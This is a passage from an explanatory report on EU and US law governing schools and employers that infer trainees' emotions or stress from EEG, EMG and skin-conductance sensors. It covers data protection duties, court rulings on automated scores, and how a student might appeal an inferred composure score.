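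Research is the most practical of these grounds. EU or national law can permit universities to study health data with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. This permission doesn't allow a school to put the study's results in a student's file.

### The Budapest Bank decision

Hungary's data protection authority dealt with several of these arguments in the Budapest Bank case of February 2022. The bank recorded its customer service calls and used software to search the recordings for keywords and signs of the speakers' emotional state. The software ranked the calls so that staff could phone dissatisfied customers back first. The bank also used the analysis to monitor the quality of employees' work.

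The bank relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working efficiently. It told callers that it recorded them, but not that software was assessing their feelings, and it gave them no effective way to object. Its impact assessment had rated the processing as high-risk but proposed no safeguards that would reduce the risk.

The authority rejected the bank's balancing of interests, ordered it to stop analysing emotions, and fined it 250 million forints (about €670,000), the largest fine the authority had imposed up to then. It held that only free and informed consent could justify analysing callers' emotions. Employees can rarely give such consent to an employer, so the ruling left Hungarian employers with almost no lawful way to analyse their staff's emotions, even before the AI Act.

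The decision on voice analysis is a clear warning to schools that completing an impact assessment does not in itself protect them. But it comes from only one country, and a court could treat wristband data differently. A graph that only the student sees is also much less intrusive than a ranking of a bank's callers.

### One recording, from headband to deletion

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Article 29 Working Party listed nine signs of high risk and advised that processing with two of them usually requires an assessment. The nursing school's system shows at least four: it evaluates people, uses sensitive data, applies new technology, and monitors people in a weak position to object.

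The data protection impact assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the school will address them. Where appropriate, the school must also ask for students' views. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority, which normally has up to eight weeks to reply. A useful assessment would also specify which results would stop the project, such as poor readings from students with braided hair.

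Checking for such errors creates a dilemma, because the school needs sensitive information about students to find out whom the sensor misreads. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), the amended AI Act now lets organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that supply them, process special category data to detect bias, provided this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards.

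**Choosing the sensor.** If the purpose is to show students when their arousal rose, skin conductance is enough and an electrode headband should not be used. A four-electrode headband that takes 256 readings a second from each electrode would collect 1,228,800 numbers in a 20-minute exercise. A skin-conductance wristband that takes four readings a second would collect 4,800, and a graph of average arousal in each of five phases needs only five. A school that only wants students to reflect on their stress could ask them to rate it after each phase and collect no physiological data.

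The wristband or the student's own phone can calculate the five averages, so the school and the software company never receive the raw trace. If the company has to handle data, its contract with the school must require it to use the data only as the school instructs. A company that trains its own commercial model on the recordings has the full responsibilities of a data controller and needs its own legal basis.

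The school should keep feedback separate from marks, in a system with its own logins where examiners have no account. A hidden column in the assessment database is a poor substitute, because an administrator can reveal it by changing one setting. The school should also log who opens each file and check the log.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping physiological data, so the school has to choose deletion dates and justify them. For an exercise on 3 March, the wristband could erase the raw signal the same day, and the school could delete any copy of the graph on 17 March, after the debriefing. Students who want to keep their graphs can save them on their own phones. Backups need a deletion date too, or a copy of the recording may remain there unnoticed.

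If physiological data are deleted early, nobody can recheck a doubtful reading. This matters little when the reading is used only for private feedback. If it affected a mark, however, the school would have to keep enough evidence for the student to dispute it, so scoring requires storing the most sensitive data for longer.

**Refusing other uses.** The GDPR allows data to be used for a new purpose without fresh consent or a specific law only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Giving a trainee private feedback has almost nothing to do with setting an insurance premium or choosing whom to hire, and these uses could have severe consequences for the trainee.

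The temptation to use stress recordings is greater in disciplinary cases. Suppose a student gives a real patient the wrong drug six months after a simulation, and a manager remembers the stress recording from that session. The recording can't show what happened on the ward. The school should refuse to release it, and should put that rule in writing before such a case arises. A court might still order disclosure, so deleting the recording protects the student better than promising not to share it.

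Army recruits may have fewer of these protections because the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. Some countries, however, extend similar rules to their armed forces.

### Will the Digital Omnibus change these rules?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Its changes to the AI Act are already law, but its proposed changes to the GDPR are not. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that, so in December 2026 Articles 9 and 22 of the GDPR still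 apply unchanged.

The proposed changes to Article 9 remain in the proposal so far, in a narrower form. White says in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the October position allows the use of sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, with added safeguards. The Council of the EU's earlier draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), shows what these two exceptions might look like.

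The first covers sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident, despite efforts to keep them out. The developer must erase the data once it finds them or, if that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, protect them from further use. A company training software on videos of students' hand movements might rely on this if some videos showed a tremor. A company training a model to infer anxiety from EEG could not, because the May draft excludes cases where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose.

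The second exception lets people prove their identity with biometric data that remain under their sole control. It would not cover inferring a mental state. Under the draft, organisations should also prefer methods without biometrics where possible, so a school that can verify identity with a student card would struggle to justify using brainwaves instead.

**Article 22** gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. Whether it will change is less certain. The first Council draft removed the Commission's changes, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed, but a softer version was back by April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note that accompanied the April draft, says this version still prohibits such decisions with limited exceptions, as the article does now. The summaries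 of the October position by White and in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) don't mention Article 22, so the May draft is the better guide to what member states intended.

The main change in that draft is to clarify that an organisation may argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Barczentewicz, who favours broader reform, complains that this point now appears only in a recital. The clarification might help a flight school that wanted software to fail cadets automatically. But if the software used health data, the school would need the cadet's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, as it does today.

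Some less prominent changes could matter more to trainees. The May draft would also require processors, such as a company that runs the headband software for a school, to build data protection into a system's design. At present that duty falls on the school, which may understand the product much less well. The draft would treat reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, but the research would have to be independent and its results verifiable. A company that quietly used old recordings to improve its product would probably not meet those requirements.

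The most disputed change concerns AI in general. The October text restores, as Article 88bis, a clause on legitimate interests in AI that the May draft had moved into the recitals. *AI* (2026), a response from the privacy campaign group noyb, states that the new article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Rudl describes it more cautiously, as still based on Article 6 and subject to a right to object. On either account, it appears to provide only an Article 6 ground, so the Article 9 prohibition would still apply. The classification of a trainee's data would then matter even more, because a company could reuse a score on its own far more easily than a recording that counts as health data.

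*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

### Neural-data laws in four US states

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. FERPA, the federal privacy law for schools, lets students inspect their education records and restricts disclosure to outsiders. But it allows staff with a "legitimate educational interest" to see those records, and an examiner could easily claim one.

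Since 2024 several states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado was first, in April 2024, and California followed that September. Montana's law took effect in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. The laws define neural data differently. The table shows how each would probably apply to the three signals, though courts have not yet tested most of these readings.

| State | EEG | EMG | Skin conductance | Students | Employees |
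|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Only if used for identification | Only if used for identification | Only if used for identification | Mostly outside at state universities and where FERPA applies | Outside |
| California | Covered | Unclear | Probably not | Covered only at larger for-profit schools | Covered at larger for-profit employers |
| Montana | Covered | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear, unless they are the device company's customers | Unclear, unless they are the device company's customers |
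| Connecticut | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Outside at colleges and universities | Outside |

Colorado's definition looks the widest, because it includes both the central and the peripheral nervous system. It places neural data within a larger category of "biological data", which also includes physiological measurements, so skin conductance and EMG could qualify even if they were not neural. However, the category includes only data used or intended for identification. It would not cover data from a training system that identifies its user by login and measures only stress.

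Like AB 1883, California's law excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, so again it may not cover EMG and probably doesn't cover skin conductance. Montana's law excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity and gives motor activity as an example, which suggests that it doesn't cover EMG either. Connecticut's law avoids this ambiguity by covering only the central nervous system.

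As with AB 1883, these definitions correspond more closely to where a sensor is worn than to what it reveals. In Connecticut, an EEG headband that estimates drowsiness collects neural data, but a wristband said to detect fear does not.

The limits on who is protected matter even more. Colorado and Connecticut exclude people acting as employees, so Colorado's neural-data law does not protect a medical resident at a Denver hospital. Connecticut also exempts colleges and universities, so its law does not protect most nursing students. A cadet who pays a private flight school might still be protected if the school does not count as a college.

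California comes closest to covering trainees, because its general privacy law applies to employees of larger businesses. The law mainly gives them a right to limit how a business uses sensitive information, and it doesn't require the business to ask first. Since January 2026, California's privacy regulations have also required these businesses to assess the risks of systems that infer students' and employees' performance or health from systematic observation. That duty isn't limited to neural data, so it can apply to a wristband. The privacy law doesn't cover public universities or most non-profit hospitals, though AB 1883 will protect their employees.

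Laws in Colorado, Montana and Connecticut rely heavily on consent, which protects a customer who can choose not to buy a meditation headset much better than it protects a trainee.

### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It addresses neural data and other bodily data used to infer mental states, so it avoids some of the gaps in how the American laws cover EEG, EMG and skin conductance.

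The recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. A hospital that collected its residents' stress scores over several years would be doing much of what the recommendation warns against. The recommendation also advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, because their brains are still developing. The United Nations often counts people up to 24 as young, which would include most nursing students. A school could reply that the concern about developing brains applies more to devices that stimulate the brain than to those that only record its activity.

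UNESCO's recommendation is not binding. UNESCO asks governments to consider it and report on what they have done, but a trainee can't sue a school for ignoring it. Its influence may be even weaker in the United States, which is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. A residents' union could still cite the passage on work when negotiating with a hospital, particularly in a state whose neural-data law doesn't cover employees.

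## How can a trainee challenge an inferred score?

A nursing student who disputes a composure score of 41 cannot check it the way an arithmetic student can recheck a sum, because nobody has a separate record of how calm the nursing student was. The student can offer the school only their own word against the model's inference.

A trainee's denial of having been overwhelmed is evidence an appeals panel can use, even though anyone who wants to pass has a reason to make it. Suppose the hypothetical detector flags 26 trainees in 100, of whom 8 were really overwhelmed. Suppose also that 60% of overwhelmed trainees deny it, as do 90% of those who were coping, whether or not the detector flagged them. Among the flagged trainees, about 5 of the 8 who were overwhelmed and 16 of the 18 who were coping will deny it. About 23% of those who deny it were therefore overwhelmed, compared with 31% of everyone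 flagged. The denial would be worthless only if both groups made it equally often. A school could make trainees' accounts more informative by asking everyone to describe the exercise in writing before anyone sees a score, when trainees don't yet know whether they have anything to deny.

### Four grounds for an appeal

A trainee can appeal an inferred score without proving what they felt. They can challenge any step used to produce it, from the skin measurement to the final mark, and each step calls for different evidence.

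| Ground | What the student might argue | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal was bad | The headband slipped during compressions | Raw signal, log of electrode contact, video with matching times | School or software company |
| The model does not work for this person | The developer tested it on almost nobody with braided hair | Error rates by group, repeat recordings, sometimes medical details | Company, except for the medical details |
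| The model inferred the wrong state | Arousal rose because the blood pressure was falling, not from panic | Video, motion data, the student's written account, the labels used in training | School, company and student |
| The state is irrelevant to the competence | The student was frightened and treated the patient correctly | Checklist results, any study linking the score to later performance | School |

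A bad signal is the easiest fault to prove, if the school has kept the recording. An engineer can see a flat line or a burst of noise without knowing anything about what the trainee felt.

Showing that a model fails for a particular trainee is much harder. A single disputed score isn't enough evidence, and the developer may never have measured error rates for similar people. The trainee may also have to reveal a prescription or a diagnosis to make the argument, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants a mark corrected.

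The student can sometimes test a disputed inference by experiment. If the same software gives a low composure score while the student calmly climbs stairs, it evidently scores exertion as distress in this student. The test is easy to run, but the school has to lend out the wristband and run the same version of the model.

A student can argue that composure is irrelevant without disputing the reading or needing any sensor data. This is often the best argument, but data protection law supports it least, because that law mainly concerns whether data are correct and lawfully used, not whether an exam tests the right things. The GDPR does require personal data to be relevant to their purpose, so the argument has some legal basis.

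### Seeing and correcting the record in the EU

If the EU's ban on emotion inference covers the system, the student's simplest challenge is that the score is illegal, whether or not it is correct. The student can complain to the national authority responsible for the AI Act, if the country has named one. They can also use data protection rights to find out what the school recorded, and to challenge systems outside the ban, such as those that score fatigue.

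Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, used the equivalent right under an earlier law after he failed the same open-book exam four times and his institute rejected his challenge to the result. When he asked for all his data, the institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, and that candidates have a right of access to them regardless of national exam rules. By the same reasoning, the nursing student can ask for the recording, the baseline and the score. The right does not extend to exam questions, so it probably doesn't extend to the model either.

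The CJEU explained that a candidate can't use the right to correct data to change wrong answers after an exam, because the exam is meant to reveal those mistakes. It gave examples of real inaccuracies, such as when somebody mixes up two scripts, part of a script goes missing, or the comments don't record what the examiner actually thought. A student whose report contains another student's wristband data could clearly use the right to have it corrected.

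A score is harder to challenge if it correctly records what the model calculated, even though the student was calm. The school could compare it to an examiner's opinion, which the file records accurately even if the examiner was wrong. The student could reply that the Court judges accuracy by the purpose for which the data was collected. A wrong exam answer still serves its purpose because it shows what the candidate doesn't know, but an error in a composure score defeats the purpose of recording it. This reply is stronger if the report presents panic as a fact than if it calls the score a model's estimate. Even if the school won, the student could at least have their account placed beside the 41, because the GDPR lets people complete a misleading record with a statement of their own.

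### When is a score itself a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision about an individual that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A school would naturally reply that its examiners make the decisions and the software only supplies a score.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument. It calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the figure to banks, which decided whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the figure can itself be the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would claim not to decide and the bank would claim not to have automated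 anything. The German court had said that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low.

MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the outcome depends on how lenders behave. The same would be true of examiners. If a school had failed 97 of the last 100 students who scored below 50, it could hardly claim that its examiners decided independently of the score. To make this argument, a student needs that figure, which only the school has.

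A partial weight is more difficult. Suppose composure counts for 10% of the mark, the examiner's practical mark for 90%, and the pass mark is 50. A student with 50 for the practical and 41 for composure gets

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 41 = 49.1

and fails. With a composure score of 50, the same student would have passed. The software decided this result even though the examiner supplied nine-tenths of the mark, but for a student with 70 in the practical, composure would have made no difference. The ruling doesn't settle whether a school in this position "draws strongly" on the score.

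If Article 22 applies, the school may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the student's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the student can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article does not specify how the reviewer should decide or what happens if the evidence no longer exists.

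### What must the school explain?

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed far more, including the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

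In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to understand "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a long description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For the nursing student, that could mean learning what the score would have been without the minutes of chest compressions.

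The information CK received suggested that she was creditworthy, but the phone company had apparently received a different profile. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any such difference. A school would have the same duty if its feedback screen showed the student a score of 55 but its automated marking used 41.

A software company may refuse to explain its model because the details are trade secrets. Under the ruling, it must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't let trade secrets override the right in every case. This helps trainees, though a student may have to wait years for a court to look at the file. A school can avoid the problem by refusing to buy any system whose supplier won't release the evidence needed for an appeal.

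The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22. If an examiner actually makes the decision, using the score as one consideration, the school could argue that it must give the student the data but doesn't have to explain the model.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* partly fills the gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those that evaluate students or employees, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

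It is less clear when a student can start using Article 86. The summer's amendments did not expressly postpone this article, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay to 2 December 2027 also covers the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk. A school could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody has to give an explanation. A student could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The student's reading fits the article's purpose better, but relying on it for an appeal before December 2027 would be unwise.

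Article 86 gives only a right to an explanation. A school could explain clearly that it failed the student because of the score of 41 and still leave the mark unchanged.

### Academic judgement in American courts

American students face another obstacle, because judges are reluctant to second-guess teachers. The University of Missouri–Kansas City dismissed Charlotte Horowitz, a medical student, after her teachers criticised her clinical work and personal hygiene. Only two of the seven independent doctors who examined her for the school had recommended that she graduate on schedule. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the constitution did not require a formal hearing. It reasoned that the school had warned her and decided carefully, and that judging a student's clinical ability was a matter for experts.

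In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Court went further and held that judges should overrule an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms that it shows the people responsible did not exercise professional judgement. The university had dismissed Scott Ewing after he failed an important written exam and had refused to let him retake it, although it had let other students do so.

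That test could help a trainee scored by a machine. Courts defer to examiners because examiners have watched the student and know the subject. If a committee copies a composure score into the file without watching the video, it is hard to see what professional judgement the court would be deferring to. A school would answer that its staff exercised judgement when they chose the software and set the pass mark, but the judgement in *Horowitz* and *Ewing* was about a particular student, and buying software involves no such judgement.

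Teachers in Houston had more success challenging secret scores. Their school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and treated low scores as a reason for dismissal. SAS kept its calculations secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. But it allowed a claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

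The software in that case also compared teachers with one another, so correcting an error in one score could change the others, and the district did not simply fix mistakes when it found them. A composure score that ranks students would have the same problem. If a score of 41 means "calmer than 41% of the class", correcting one student's recording could change another student's rank.

A nursing student can't rely on the Houston case as easily as a teacher can. The teachers had a constitutionally protected interest in their jobs, while the Supreme Court only assumed for the sake of argument that Horowitz and Ewing had such an interest in their studies. The constitutional right to fair procedure also binds only public bodies, so a student at a private college would have to rely on the college's own rules or on contract law. FERPA lets students ask for corrections to inaccurate records, but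 the Department of Education interprets this as covering a wrongly recorded grade, not an undeserved one, a limit similar to the one in *Nowak*.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, the same day as AB 1883, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing what happened and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

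Since AB 1883 already forbids most employers to infer emotions, SB 947 will matter more for systems that estimate other things, such as workload. Suppose a hospital dismisses a medical resident mainly because a wristband rated the resident's workload as too high. Once somebody shows that the hospital used the system for the dismissal, the hospital must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The hospital should bear this burden because it has the records.

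However, the protection has a serious weakness because the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. A manager could see that the sweat trace rises where the software found overload and declare the finding confirmed. That would show only that the software had read the trace, not that the resident was overloaded. Proper corroboration would come from an independent source, such as a supervisor's account of the resident's work, which the law permits but does not require.

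The law also gives no right to appeal or to correct data. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* analyzes a 2025 bill, one version of which would have required employers to tell workers about both rights. Newsom vetoed that bill, and Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) reports that his objections included the burden of notifying workers in advance. SB 947 doesn't cover students unless they are also employees. It also doesn't define a disciplinary decision, so a hospital that gave a resident a low grade and delayed the next stage of training could argue that neither action was disciplinary.

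### Robin Pocornie's case against VU Amsterdam

During the pandemic, VU Amsterdam supervised online exams with Proctorio, a program that had to detect a student's face before the exam could start. It repeatedly failed to detect the face of Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics. Pocornie, who is Black, suspected that her skin colour was the reason. The university denied this, saying that other students had also had trouble logging in.

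With help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, because research had shown that such software generally performs worse on darker skin. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the university had not disclosed how long other students took to log in, and an outside investigation for Proctorio had not been published. The institute gave the university ten weeks to disprove the presumption. Its rulings are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages.

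Pocornie lost on the main point in October 2023, when the institute held in its final ruling that the university had not discriminated by using the software. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university had shown other causes for her login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The institute also accepted that a university under pressure from the pandemic could rely on Proctorio's own information instead of testing the software first.

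Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the institute did find discrimination in how the university handled her complaint. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the finding more mildly, as a lack of sufficient care. The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure.

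The interim ruling is useful to other trainees because Pocornie shifted the burden of proof to the university using general research on the technology and her own experience, without having to examine the software. A student with thick braided hair might similarly use published evidence of poor electrode contact. But the university then relied on records that Pocornie did not have, and the outcome depended on them.

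The explanation about glasses also shows the limits of discrimination law. People who wear glasses still get a worse exam if the software works poorly for them, but glasses are not usually a protected characteristic. A left-handed surgeon misread by a brain-based model might have the same problem. Schools therefore need an appeal route for anyone the system works poorly for, whether or not that counts as discrimination. A school buying headbands today also can't use an emergency as an excuse for not testing them.

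### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that EU law protects people much better against data collection than against the inferences drawn from their data. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they point to rulings such as *Nowak*, which leave little room to challenge the content of an assessment. They propose a new right covering inferences that are hard to verify, lead to important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation. A composure score that affects a trainee's certification meets all three conditions.

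Under their proposal, an organisation would have to show, before using such an inference, that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. This would help the nursing student because the school would have to defend the link between sweat and composure, and the link between composure and nursing, before failing anyone. But "reasonable" is vague. A school might satisfy a lenient court with a published accuracy figure, although such figures often come from tests on the same people or film clips as the training data.

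Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) notes that Article 22 grants a right to contest decisions but hardly describes it. The paper compares systems for handling objections by whether they fix the steps in detail or set only a general standard, and by whether they give the person substantive grounds for winning or only a procedure. A school that offers "a review by a member of staff" has only a general standard and no grounds. It could easily do better by setting deadlines, naming the evidence it must release, and stating that a score will be overturned if any of the four grounds in the table above succeeds.

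A fixed procedure has its own danger, since staff can follow each step without seriously reconsidering anything. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, therefore want designers to build the means of objecting into the system from the start. They reviewed earlier research and drew five features from it. A composure system could include all five:

- Built-in safeguards: the software gives no score when electrode contact is poor.
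- Control over the decision: the student can mark the minutes of compressions before the score becomes final.
- Explanations: the report shows which minutes lowered the score.
- Requests for human review: the student can ask for one from the same page as the result.
- Tools for outside scrutiny: a students' union can have an expert run test recordings through the model.

Alfrink and colleagues offer a framework but no trial evidence that people subject to such systems get fairer results. The safeguard against poor sensor contact looks the most valuable, because it would prevent some bad scores without anyone having to appeal.

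### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

A common objection is that human review achieves little because people tend to agree with computers, and there is evidence for this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed problems it didn't mention, and they sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who reads "composure 41" before watching a video has no reliable instrument to check the score against, and might interpret every pause as panic.

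The remedy is to have two examiners watch a video of the resuscitation and mark it on the ordinary checklist without seeing the inferred score. They might still guess that any video sent for review belongs to a student with a low score, so the school should mix it with videos of students who did not appeal. Whoever decides the appeal can then compare the examiners' marks with the sensor evidence.

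A school can also measure how much its reviewers defer to the scores. It could show them old videos with composure scores of 41 or 71 assigned at random, so that the performances in both groups would be equally good on average. If reviewers passed 60% of the performances labelled 41 and 85% of those labelled 71, the labels would account for the gap of 25 percentage points. Reviewers with such a gap should not see scores. Teaching them about the bias is a weaker safeguard, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

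The objection is a good reason to distrust a review in which a manager reads the score and signs a form, but it is much weaker against a review by people who never see the score and have the authority to overturn the result.

### The nursing student's appeal

Suppose the nursing school is in a country that allows schools to score students on inferred emotions but gives people the same right of access to their data as the GDPR does. On 2 June the student takes the final simulated cardiac arrest. Immediately afterwards, before seeing any result, the student writes: "Exhausted by compressions. Alarmed when the pressure dropped, then fine." On 9 June the student learns that they passed every item on the checklist but failed the exam because of the score of 41.

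The next day, the student asks for the evidence and names all four grounds. The school stops any scheduled deletion and suspends the fail, so the student can start a supervised placement while the appeal continues. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for access, which makes the deadline 10 July. For a fair appeal, the school must have kept at least the following:

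- The raw signal, with its log of electrode contact. This shows that the headband lost contact for four minutes, and that the software filled the gap with a typical value from earlier students.
- The baseline, with the time and place of the recording. The student was sitting quietly, so the comparison takes no account of exertion.
- The exact version of the model and its settings. The company updated the model in May, and the school can still run the version it used on 2 June.
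- The error rates for new people, separately for relevant groups. The company tested 60 people, only two of whom had braided hair like the student's, so it has no meaningful figure for them.
- The video, synchronised with the signal. It shows six minutes of compressions. It also shows the student's arousal rising as the blood pressure fell, just before the student called for help.

The video also shows classmates, and the school has to respect their rights. It can blur their faces and still let the student see what happened.

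The software had calculated the 41 by averaging one score for each of the 20 minutes. The six minutes of compressions averaged 20, the four filled minutes each scored 35, and the other ten averaged 56:

(6 × 20 + 4 × 35 + 10 × 56) / 20 = 41.

Leaving out the filled minutes raises the average only to 42.5. Leaving out the compressions raises it to 50, a pass, and leaving out both raises it to 56. These figures don't prove that the student was calm, but the result depends on whether the software counts physical effort as a loss of composure, and the school has no evidence that it should.

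The missing error rates show why it matters who has to prove the score right or wrong. If the burden is on the student, the lack of testing on people with braided hair counts against them, because they can't prove a fault that nobody has looked for. The school can't use the model to fail this student until somebody has tested it properly if the burden is on the school instead. Deleted recordings also count against a student who has to prove the score wrong, which gives the school a reason not to keep them.

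The school also chose the system, controls the records, and can negotiate with the company. So it should have to show that the signal was reliable, that the model works for people like this student, that it inferred the right state, and that the state is relevant to nursing. The student should only have to say which of these they dispute, much as Pocornie first had to raise a credible doubt.

Other people can check what an examiner's mark refers to. If an examiner claims that a student gave the wrong dose, the student and a second examiner can both watch the video. Nobody can see the student's composure, so the school has to supply other evidence for a score that claims to measure it. Schools might object that no exam could meet such a standard, since examiners can't prove that their own marks are correct either, but an exam doesn't need this extra evidence when others can check the performance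 themselves.

Two examiners who have seen neither the score nor the student's name then mark the blurred video alongside eight others. Both pass the student on every item. On 24 July an appeals officer who has never taught the student removes the composure score, because the school has established none of the four points. The exam result becomes a pass on the checklist alone. The officer sends written reasons to the student and a correction to the placement office, which had received the original fail.

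If the examiners had instead seen a dangerous mistake that the first examiner missed, the school could have dealt with it under its ordinary rules, with a separate right of appeal. The school still could not have kept the score of 41 as a reason for failing the student.

The school rechecks every other student whose missing minutes the software filled in, including those who never appealed. It then deletes the recording once the time limit for any further challenge has passed, as the reasoning in *Nowak* would require.
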